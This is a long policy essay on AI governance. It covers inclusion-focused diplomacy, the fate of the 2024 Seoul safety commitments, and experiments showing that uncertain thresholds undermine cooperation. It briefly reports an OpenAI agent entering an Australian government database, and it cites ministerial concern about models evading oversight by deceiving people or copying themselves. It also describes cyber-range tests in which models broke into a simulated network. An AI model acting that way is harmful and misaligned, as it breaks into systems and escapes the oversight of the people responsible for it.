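Indian officials use "inclusion" mainly to mean that AI should reach farms, clinics and schools at low cost and in local languages. At the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governance should go beyond managing risks and ensure fair access, particularly for the Global South. India has acted on this at home. MP-IDSA reports that the government offers start-ups about 34,000 specialised chips at subsidised rates, and that India has language models covering around 20 Indian languages and a public library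 of over 1,000 datasets.

MP-IDSA also voices a suspicion, widespread outside the rich countries, that governments controlling advanced AI may use words such as "safe" and "responsible" as a pretext for refusing to share it. It proposes defining "unsafe" precisely and openly, so that nobody can stretch the word to keep a competitor out. A precise definition would help even people who care only about catastrophe, because developers can easily dodge a vague threshold.

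MP-IDSA's case against binding rules is less convincing. It fears that strict regulation would hold back innovation in the Global South and preserve rich countries' lead. Like Vance's complaint about the GDPR, this argument is stronger against rules that cover every farming app than against a duty on the few companies that train frontier models, since hardly any of those companies are in the Global South.

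Critics think industrial policy lies behind the talk of inclusion. A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute argued that India was advertising its population to foreign companies as a way to scale while speaking of leadership for the Global South. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had programmes in India in education, farming or health. The institute cites India's digital payment system as a warning, because it is an open public protocol but its main apps now belong to Google and Walmart. It fears that Indian AI start-ups will likewise depend on models and data centres that American companies control.

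The payments example can be read more favourably, because Indians did get a system that works across banks, whoever owns the apps. India is also not unusual in using a summit to help its own industry. A fairer test is whether other countries gain anything. MP-IDSA wanted India to promote a shared pool of computing power for researchers across the Global South, which would have been a real transfer of resources, but the New Delhi Declaration does not commit anyone to such a pool.

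### China's version

China's government has built an organisation around inclusion. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to accompany it.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026) notes that it is not part of the UN system. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, but Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia also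 signed, so the group is not limited to Washington's adversaries. About a month later, the total had reached 38 countries.

By late 2026 there was still little to judge WAICO on. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms that China was the first country to do so. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

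The most tangible offer so far is training. China has promised 5,000 places on AI courses for people from developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). If a hundred countries shared them equally, each would get 50. That would be a lot for a government that employs no AI specialists, though one course isn't enough to teach someone to evaluate a frontier model.

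China's case for inclusion also addresses AI's dangers. Xi called for AI that stays under human control at the Shanghai conference, according to Ma and Zhang's *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), a report for the state-run Global Times. In the same speech he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing usually refers to American export controls. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues make a similar complaint about technological blockades in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, but they want a framework centred on the UN. It is unclear whether WAICO will feed into such a framework or compete with it. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates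 first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Many Western analysts see this as a bid for followers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing is courting the Global South for help in setting norms. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, makes China's offer attractive because it ranked in the top three on one index of model performance and costs much less to run than its American rivals. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* reports that academics disagree over how far WAICO will extend Chinese influence in the way the Belt and Road infrastructure programme did.

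The suspicion is probably justified, but that doesn't mean the members are being fooled. A country courted by both China and the United States can bargain with both, and American officials were offering technology and finance of their own in New Delhi. That only works while a country is free to deal with both sides. In August, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A good test of whether WAICO serves its smaller members will be whether it trains their engineers to find faults in Chinese models and lets them publish the results.

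### The small states' version

Barbados's leader, Mia Mottley, argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, and complained that small states seldom get to share their perspective on "the rules that affect them". Her argument is harder to dismiss as self-promotion because small states have no AI industry to promote and no hope of leading a bloc. It also challenges rich countries' tendency to treat safety as the priority and capacity-building as aid, since a government that can't understand an AI system can't enforce even a good safety rule about it.

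Mottley also differs from the Indian analysts on regulation. They want lighter duties for developing countries, while Mottley wants heavier duties for sellers, including a duty to let buyers switch a model off. Mottley also argues that only governments willing to legislate can limit concentrated power. A Nordic signatory of the Call for Control could agree with nearly all of Mottley's position.

The difficulty is that a small state has little leverage on its own. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked its terms could stop selling there with little loss. A joint demand from the whole Caribbean would be harder to ignore, and one from the African Union much harder, so the argument works best as a reason for small states to buy together. A switch also gives no protection against a model that the country never bought. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government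 database, for example, did not arrive through a sales contract. A small state needs early warning of that kind of harm, and somebody at home who can act on it.

### What the UN has built

The UN is the obvious forum for countries that belong to no smaller grouping, and in 2024 the United States and China both sought their support there. In March the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable ...". MP-IDSA counts 125 co-sponsors. A Chinese-led resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building followed in July, with over 140. Neither resolution is binding. The title of the American resolution shows that the United States also presented safe AI as a means of development at the time. Kratsios later complained about the UN's "atmosphere of fear".

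UN members created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. In November 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, helped lead the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), published in *Fortune*, they wrote that 170 countries took part in the Dialogue's Geneva meeting in July 2026 and found some common ground. The panel presented its first assessment of the evidence at the same meeting and followed it with a brief on capacity-building in November.

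The Dialogue in Geneva brought in many governments that the summits and the G7 had not. Guterres said that 111 of the 170 countries there had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. That can't be literally true, because it would leave only 59 that had, and 87 countries had endorsed the New Delhi text five months earlier. With attendance in Geneva so high, most of those 87 must have been present. Guterres may have meant a narrower kind of discussion.

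Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel between the two before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027, and a trust fund so that poorer governments, researchers and campaigners can afford to attend. They also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which is close to what the Nordic leaders demanded in the same week. In this forum, at least, people who work for wide participation have not asked for weaker safety rules in return, though rules agreed by so many countries could still end up weaker.

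Money is a problem as well. Gill said countries could use the risk framework Guterres called for in Bridgetown to build their own safety institutions, and that it is "not a treaty" or regulation. A poor country can do little with such a framework unless someone pays for the engineers. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

### Governments and their citizens

All of these versions measure inclusion by which countries take part, but a government's participation doesn't guarantee that its people are represented. The AI Now Institute complained that earlier summits had reserved their second day for closed-door talks between governments and companies, with only a "vanishingly small minority" of civil society groups present. It expected the New Delhi summit to give these groups only a limited opening and asked whether they should attend. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora describe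 the Geneva meeting as more open, with civil society present alongside industry, though they helped to run it.

The distinction matters for safety because governments cause some of the near-term harms. Iluobe and Selvan list surveillance as one misuse, and a ministry with new computers and newly trained engineers can use them to watch its critics as easily as to test foreign models. Supporters of inclusion can reply that only a state can pass a law or bar a product from the market, so protecting people has to involve governments. That is true, and it is a reason to fund local researchers and journalists along with ministries. India has taken part in every AI summit, yet the AI Now Institute reports that automated decisions in the country have locked people out of welfare benefits, with little accountability for the mistakes.

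## What happened to earlier commitments when the framing changed

Enough time has passed to check many of the promises governments and companies made in 2023 and 2024, when the AI summits focused mainly on catastrophe. Several fell due around the Paris summit of February 2025, whose hosts had turned to other subjects. Four have enough of a public record to follow: the safety pledges companies made at the Seoul summit, a plan ministers made there to work out thresholds for severe risk, the national AI safety institutes, and the International AI Safety Report. The table applies the four tests of stability to each. It splits the company pledges in two because the companies treated the two parts very differently.

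| Commitment | Did the parties stay? | Did the content survive? | Did they deliver on time? | Did the institution keep its task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will publish safety frameworks | Yes, and four more joined | Yes, and some laws now require it | About nine of the original sixteen did | No outside body enforces the pledge |
| Companies will stop if they cannot contain a severe risk | No known withdrawals | Four leading developers weakened it | One public test, in August 2026 | Each company judges itself |
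| Ministers will work on shared risk thresholds | No known withdrawals | Missing from the Paris and New Delhi texts | No | There was none |
| Governments will support AI safety institutes | Britain and the United States kept theirs | Yes, under new names | Testing continues | Largely in Britain, partly in the United States |
| Scientists will keep reporting on AI risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, twice | Yes |

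### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In its framework, each company sets its own thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

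The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, including their promise to stop, as long as they published their reasons. The pledge applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that fell behind could argue that it had nothing to report.

Earlier promises of this kind had a poor record. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute the agreed access. Governments were then talking about catastrophe more than they would again until 2026, and the Paris summit was still almost a year away.

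### Who published a framework

METR, an AI evaluator, keeps a list of company frameworks. Its entry for 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, names eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver had published a framework in 2024, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. So at least nine of the original sixteen companies were roughly on time, even though the summit that marked their deadline was largely about other subjects by then.

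Not all nine companies published frameworks because of the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in the month of the Seoul summit, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The other six may have acted because they signed, though some might have followed the industry leaders anyway.

After the deadline, progress nearly stopped. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in May 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted the same number in December. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the pledge after Seoul, so only ten of the original sixteen had published frameworks. Of the other six, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's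 document dealt with AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published no qualifying framework.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter standard and found fault even with companies that did publish. A week after the Paris summit, it found that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

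*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025. They may have cared more about domestic expectations, since leading Chinese developers have signed a separate set of safety commitments at home. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, which signed in Seoul and also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By the summer of 2026 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It signed the Paris Call that November.

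### Whether anyone could tell if companies complied

It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

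The promise to publish has since become firmer, because the EU, California and New York have begun to require developers to write frameworks for catastrophic risk, partly modelled on the voluntary ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached. The state laws are also stricter than OpenAI's voluntary framework in one respect, because they cover smaller harms. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The state laws cover harm that causes just over fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage.

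### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the template for many other frameworks. It matched levels of dangerous ability with levels of protection. The company promised to pause development and release if a model reached the next level before the protections were ready. On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi declaration came out, Anthropic published version 3.0 without that promise.

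The company had not lowered any existing safeguard, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. It kept its protections against models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. But it turned some of its stricter future obligations, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. It would also try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar.

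Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing did not prove them dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", and safety had made little headway at the US federal level.
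- The strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently not possible".

The second reason is the most direct evidence that a change of framing weakened a safety commitment, because the company that weakened it says so. But the company is an interested party, and a company under commercial pressure would rather blame politics than its investors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave a reason more to do with competition at the time, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

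The earlier promise was also weaker than most people thought. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened this exception, so that the company could lower its protections if any competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic had therefore made its pause depend on its rivals by October 2024, before Trump's election and the Paris summit, while the catastrophe framing was still fairly strong in diplomacy.

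Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy but came to prefer it to a promise the company would probably not have kept. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse.

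### What other developers did

By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, which may affect how it grades companies, but Anthropic's own account supports the finding about Anthropic. The finding doesn't show that the other companies copied Anthropic. OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025, so any weakening in it came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026, after version 3.0, so they could have copied it.

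Some of those revisions also covered more dangers, even as leading developers promised less about when they would stop. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model inside the company, and Meta added provisions on loss of control.

Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or halting frontier development in the first half of 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expressed support. But all of them made it conditional on several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify. None of them offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. A company that promised to stop alone would lose its place in the market, but a promise to stop together requires nothing of it until someone negotiates an agreement.

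### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

Under one of these frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had said it would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

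OpenAI also slowed other work that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the newest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Monitoring the models took about a fifth as much computing power as the models themselves used. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model and announced stronger safeguards for its release.

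OpenAI delayed valuable work under a voluntary framework while the US government was still arguing against new restrictions, and a month before the Nordic leaders published their Call for Control. This is evidence that voluntary thresholds can change what a company does. But the framework doesn't fully explain the delay. The Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed OpenAI, which cited both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

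It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise. Some training and testing of Astra continued where the new controls were in place, which isn't a halt in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could answer that it had only promised to halt until it *specified* the safeguards, which it did in the announcement itself. The wording supports either reading, which is consistent with Stelling and colleagues' complaint about vagueness. The company's leaders could also have overruled its internal safety group, which only makes recommendations. Within two weeks of invoking the framework, OpenAI had decided to revise it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

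### The thresholds that ministers were to discuss

The companies set their own thresholds partly because governments had not set any. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative said they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They wrote that the risks could be severe if a model could help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

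The Paris statement, issued nine months later, included neither the thresholds nor the proposals for them that the ministers had hoped to have ready, and no summit text since has included them either. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the subject. The Paris Call of November 2026 discusses loss of control but sets no common limits. Officials may have continued the work in private.

At the Seoul summit, countries had only a "plan" to collaborate, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so a government could do almost nothing without breaking its word. The British government made the results sound firmer than they were. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), it announced that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards" against models that evade oversight. In the signed text,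 ministers had only acknowledged that such work was necessary. China attended the summit but did not sign the text.

Something like a common threshold has since emerged in US state legislation. California's law, New York's and an Illinois measure use the same definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a number for the amount of harm. The ministers never agreed on a number. But the definition doesn't specify which abilities make a model likely to cause that much harm, which is the harder question the ministers had set out to answer.

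### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the international network later dropped "safety" from its name. From the names alone, a reader might conclude that governments had given up on AI safety.

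Britain did almost the opposite, keeping potential catastrophes in its institute's work but dropping some present-day harms. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The renamed institute's website still carries *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, which gives guidance on how companies should write the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

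The institute is also still testing models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, it reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access, so a real company might have been harder to break into. The institute still judged that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. A government body had checked a company's judgement about its own threshold, as people at Bletchley had hoped such institutes would. But the tests were not a condition of release. GPT-6 Astra was already in public use when the institute published its findings, and the institute cannot block a model.

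The American centre changed more. It kept the job of testing advanced models for dangers to national security, but the Commerce Department also wanted it to assess rivals' models and defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Its staff may run many of the same tests as before, but they now work for an administration that treats the results mainly as a national asset, so it is harder to know what the centre would share with other countries.

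The same department has also gone further than anyone promised at Seoul. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. No government had stopped a frontier model by legal order under the catastrophe framing, yet an administration that rejects the language of AI safety did so. It acted alone and for reasons of American security, so other countries can't count on similar protection.

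The international network is the hardest of these bodies to judge, because national institutes can share a great deal or very little under the same arrangement. At Seoul, ministers planned to share testing methods and data "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines. The network still exists, and the signatories of the Paris Call referred to it in November 2026.

### The International AI Safety Report

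The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley changed least. At Seoul, ministers welcomed an interim version, looked forward to a final one before the Paris summit, and resolved to support future reports. The scientists published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. They kept "safety" in the title and continued to cover loss of control while the summits turned to other subjects.

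They have also tracked other commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study by Stelling and colleagues and another on whether AI companies kept their voluntary promises to the White House, so a government that reads the report can find out how its industry partners have behaved.

The promise to publish a report was probably easier to keep than the others. A report costs little by government standards, and it doesn't require ministers to block a model or companies to delay one. The report's future is less certain now that the UN has its own scientific panel. If governments decide that one assessment is enough, they could end the report even if they are still concerned about the risks.

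### What caused the changes

Names were a poor guide to which commitments survived. Britain's AI Safety Institute kept testing for catastrophic risks after "safety" was removed from its name. Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without renaming the policy.

Some backsliding came before governments stopped talking about catastrophe, and some of the best compliance came just as the framing was changing, so the change alone doesn't explain the broken promises. Three of the four developers that had agreed to give access before release were already behind in April 2024, and Anthropic made its pause conditional on competitors that October. Most of the companies that ever published a framework had done so by the Paris summit.

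Changes of government explain part of the shift in American policy, particularly the centre's new tasks, but they explain much less about why the thresholds were dropped. France signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and hosted the Paris summit under the same president, Emmanuel Macron. India also signed it, and Narendra Modi was still prime minister when the New Delhi summit left thresholds out. In Britain, where a different party took power, the new government renamed the institute but kept its main work.

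Commercial pressure fits the companies' behaviour better. They mostly kept the promise that only required them to write a document, and softened the one that could lose them months of sales. But Anthropic also faced competitors in 2023, when it first promised to pause, so competition alone doesn't explain why it changed its mind in 2026. Rising capabilities help explain the change. In 2023 the higher thresholds were a long way off, so a promise about them demanded little. By 2026 models were approaching them, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure its policy before it reached the higher levels.

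OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests the outcome also depends on whether a company can do what the threshold requires. OpenAI was able to isolate its test environments and monitor its models within weeks, at considerable cost. Anthropic believed it might never meet its highest security standard without help from governments. A company has some reason to obey a rule that delays it for a month, but it has a strong reason to rewrite the rule first if obeying could mean stopping indefinitely while its rivals continue.

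Vague wording explains the difference between the two Seoul promises better than the other factors do. Both promises were made at the same summit, within a day of each other and under the same framing. The companies promised to publish a document by a deadline, and most of them did. The ministers stated only an ambition to agree on a threshold, and nothing came of it. The comparison is imperfect because a company can publish a document alone, but a threshold needs the agreement of 27 governments. Clear wording also wasn't enough to make every company comply, since Mistral and Zhipu ignored the deadline.

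The change of framing still mattered, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the dangers by the time it reached its higher thresholds and would help it meet the requirements at those levels. When Washington concentrated on competitiveness instead, the company lost one of the conditions its plan was based on. Despite this shift, California, New York and the EU were all beginning to require safety frameworks by February 2026.

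The new framing had a clearer effect on the thresholds. The ministers had assigned no institution to draft them and had left the next step to the following summit, whose French hosts chose other subjects. The plan therefore lapsed without any government having to withdraw from it or argue against it. The British institute and the Safety Report, by contrast, had staff or authors who could continue their work whatever the hosts put on the agenda.

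## Whether fear of catastrophe holds an agreement together

Most promises about AI have no court or inspector behind them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a deep promise between rivals needs some way to leave a defector worse off. People who put catastrophe first could answer that the catastrophe itself would do this. A government that expected its own cheating to bring on a disaster would keep its word out of fear, without anyone else having to punish it. The economist Scott Barrett made this argument about the climate in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries have enough to lose by crossing a known threshold, he wrote, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

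### A condition for keeping a promise

The condition below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose several states have promised to restrain their AI development. A state keeps its promise when

p × C ≥ c + L − t

Here C is what the state would lose in a catastrophe, and p is the chance that its own defection causes it. The burden of restraint is c, and L is the value of the lead the state would gain by defecting. The variable t represents the benefits a defector forfeits, such as access to other members' models or test results.

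Diplomats who warn of catastrophe mostly try to raise C. Those who stress competitiveness raise L, and often c as well, by describing safety rules as a burden. The inclusion framing's offers of training, computing power or a vote raise t. Speakers pay much less attention to p, although it matters as much as C. p is zero if the disaster would happen whatever a state did, or if the other states' restraint would prevent it anyway. In either case, even a terrified government has no selfish reason to hold back.

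Suppose there are ten identical states, with C = 20 and c = 4, and that L and t are zero, so only fear of disaster can hold the agreement together. Every state knows that disaster will be avoided if at least eight of them restrain themselves. If exactly eight do, any one of them that left would save 4 but lose 20 in the disaster it caused, so each stays. The other two race and give up nothing. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own choice.

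In another equilibrium, no state holds back, because a state that did so alone would lose 4 and prevent nothing. Even when states know the danger point, they have to agree on who will hold back and believe that the others will.

Now suppose nobody knows how many states must hold back to prevent the disaster, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each state that holds back lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which reduces its own expected loss by 2. But it loses 4 by holding back, so it races. The other nine states reason the same way, so the disaster happens and each state loses 20. If all ten had held back, each would have lost only 4.

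The disaster is equally bad in both cases, but p has fallen from 1 to 0.1. A worse disaster could still save the agreement, since a tenth of 40 would offset what a state loses through restraint. Better knowledge could also save it. If the states learned that the number lay between seven and ten, the last state to join would lower the risk by a quarter, which is worth 5, and all ten could stay in the agreement.

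Distrust weakens the agreement too. Suppose all ten states must hold back, and one thinks each of the other nine is 80 percent likely to do so, independently. The chance that all nine will is about 13 percent, so its restraint is worth about 2.7. If it thought each was 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance would be about 39 percent and its restraint would be worth nearly 8. Inspections that raised its confidence that much would save the agreement without making anyone more afraid. António Guterres warned in September 2026 that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

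### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people behave this way by running a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They did not tell the students that the game was about the climate, so the results may apply to other dangers.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool, and could keep any money left over. Every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost money. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions, but neither was binding.

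In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, the threshold stayed at 150, but a spinning wheel set the loss somewhere between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided it.

Cooperation collapsed when students didn't know the threshold, which the wheel set at anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. With a loss of €15, groups pooled an average of 151 chips when they knew the threshold and 77 when they did not. Of the 20 groups that faced an unknown threshold, with or without an unknown loss, 16 were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had cut their risk to between 80 and 93 percent, but they all suffered the loss too.

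The reason is the same as in the ten-state example. Between 100 and 200, each additional expensive chip lowered the risk by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. The chip also earned the buyer €0.05, but it cost €1.

The students' promises became less reliable as well. With a known threshold and a fixed loss, 98 percent of them gave at least what they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged, although they had proposed higher targets for the group. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. One should therefore expect even governments that sincerely fear a disaster to follow strong declarations with weak action if they don't know where the threshold lies.

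Much of the argument about AI concerns how bad a catastrophe would be, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference in this experiment. Even the smallest possible loss, however, was larger than the cost of a fair share, so we can learn little from the result about a government that thinks the loss might be zero. Trump implied that it might be when he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax in September 2026.

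A known threshold also has the weakness that one dishonest party can ruin the agreement when every party is essential. In both of the groups that failed to reach 150 chips, a single student had given far less than promised.

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how precisely people need to know the threshold. They compared five ranges centred on 150 chips, with ten groups for each. Their model predicted that cooperation could hold only if the range was no wider than 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip.

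| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so they probably describe the same groups. The new evidence is in the middle rows. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made students more honest but saved no groups. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 made four groups safe and gave the other six at least a 30 percent chance of escaping catastrophe.

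These games lasted a single round, whereas governments learn about a danger over years. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore used a ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six had to save enough to prevent a disaster that would cost each player 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. Others knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

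By the end, 90 percent of the groups that had known the figure all along had saved $120, compared with 30 percent of those that never received a warning. A warning that the figure lay between $84 and $156 hardly helped, with 40 percent of groups saving $120. When the warning gave a range of $108 to $132, 70 percent did. The difference between 30 and 70 percent was not statistically significant with so few groups, but players contributed significantly more after the narrower warning than players who received none. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower warning saved the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

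All three experiments used small sums of money and players with equal resources. The players knew the range and the odds, while governments facing AI know neither, which probably makes cooperation harder. The players also couldn't gain a military or commercial lead by holding back money. On the other hand, governments can inspect, reward and punish each other, which the players couldn't do.

Fear did have some effect even when the threshold was unknown. In the 2012 game, about a third of these students gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Governments and companies have likewise mostly kept the AI promises that were easy to keep, such as writing reports and publishing frameworks. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none at all. Warning of catastrophe may therefore be better than keeping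 quiet, even if the warning can't secure the more demanding measures.

### Red lines for a danger nobody can locate

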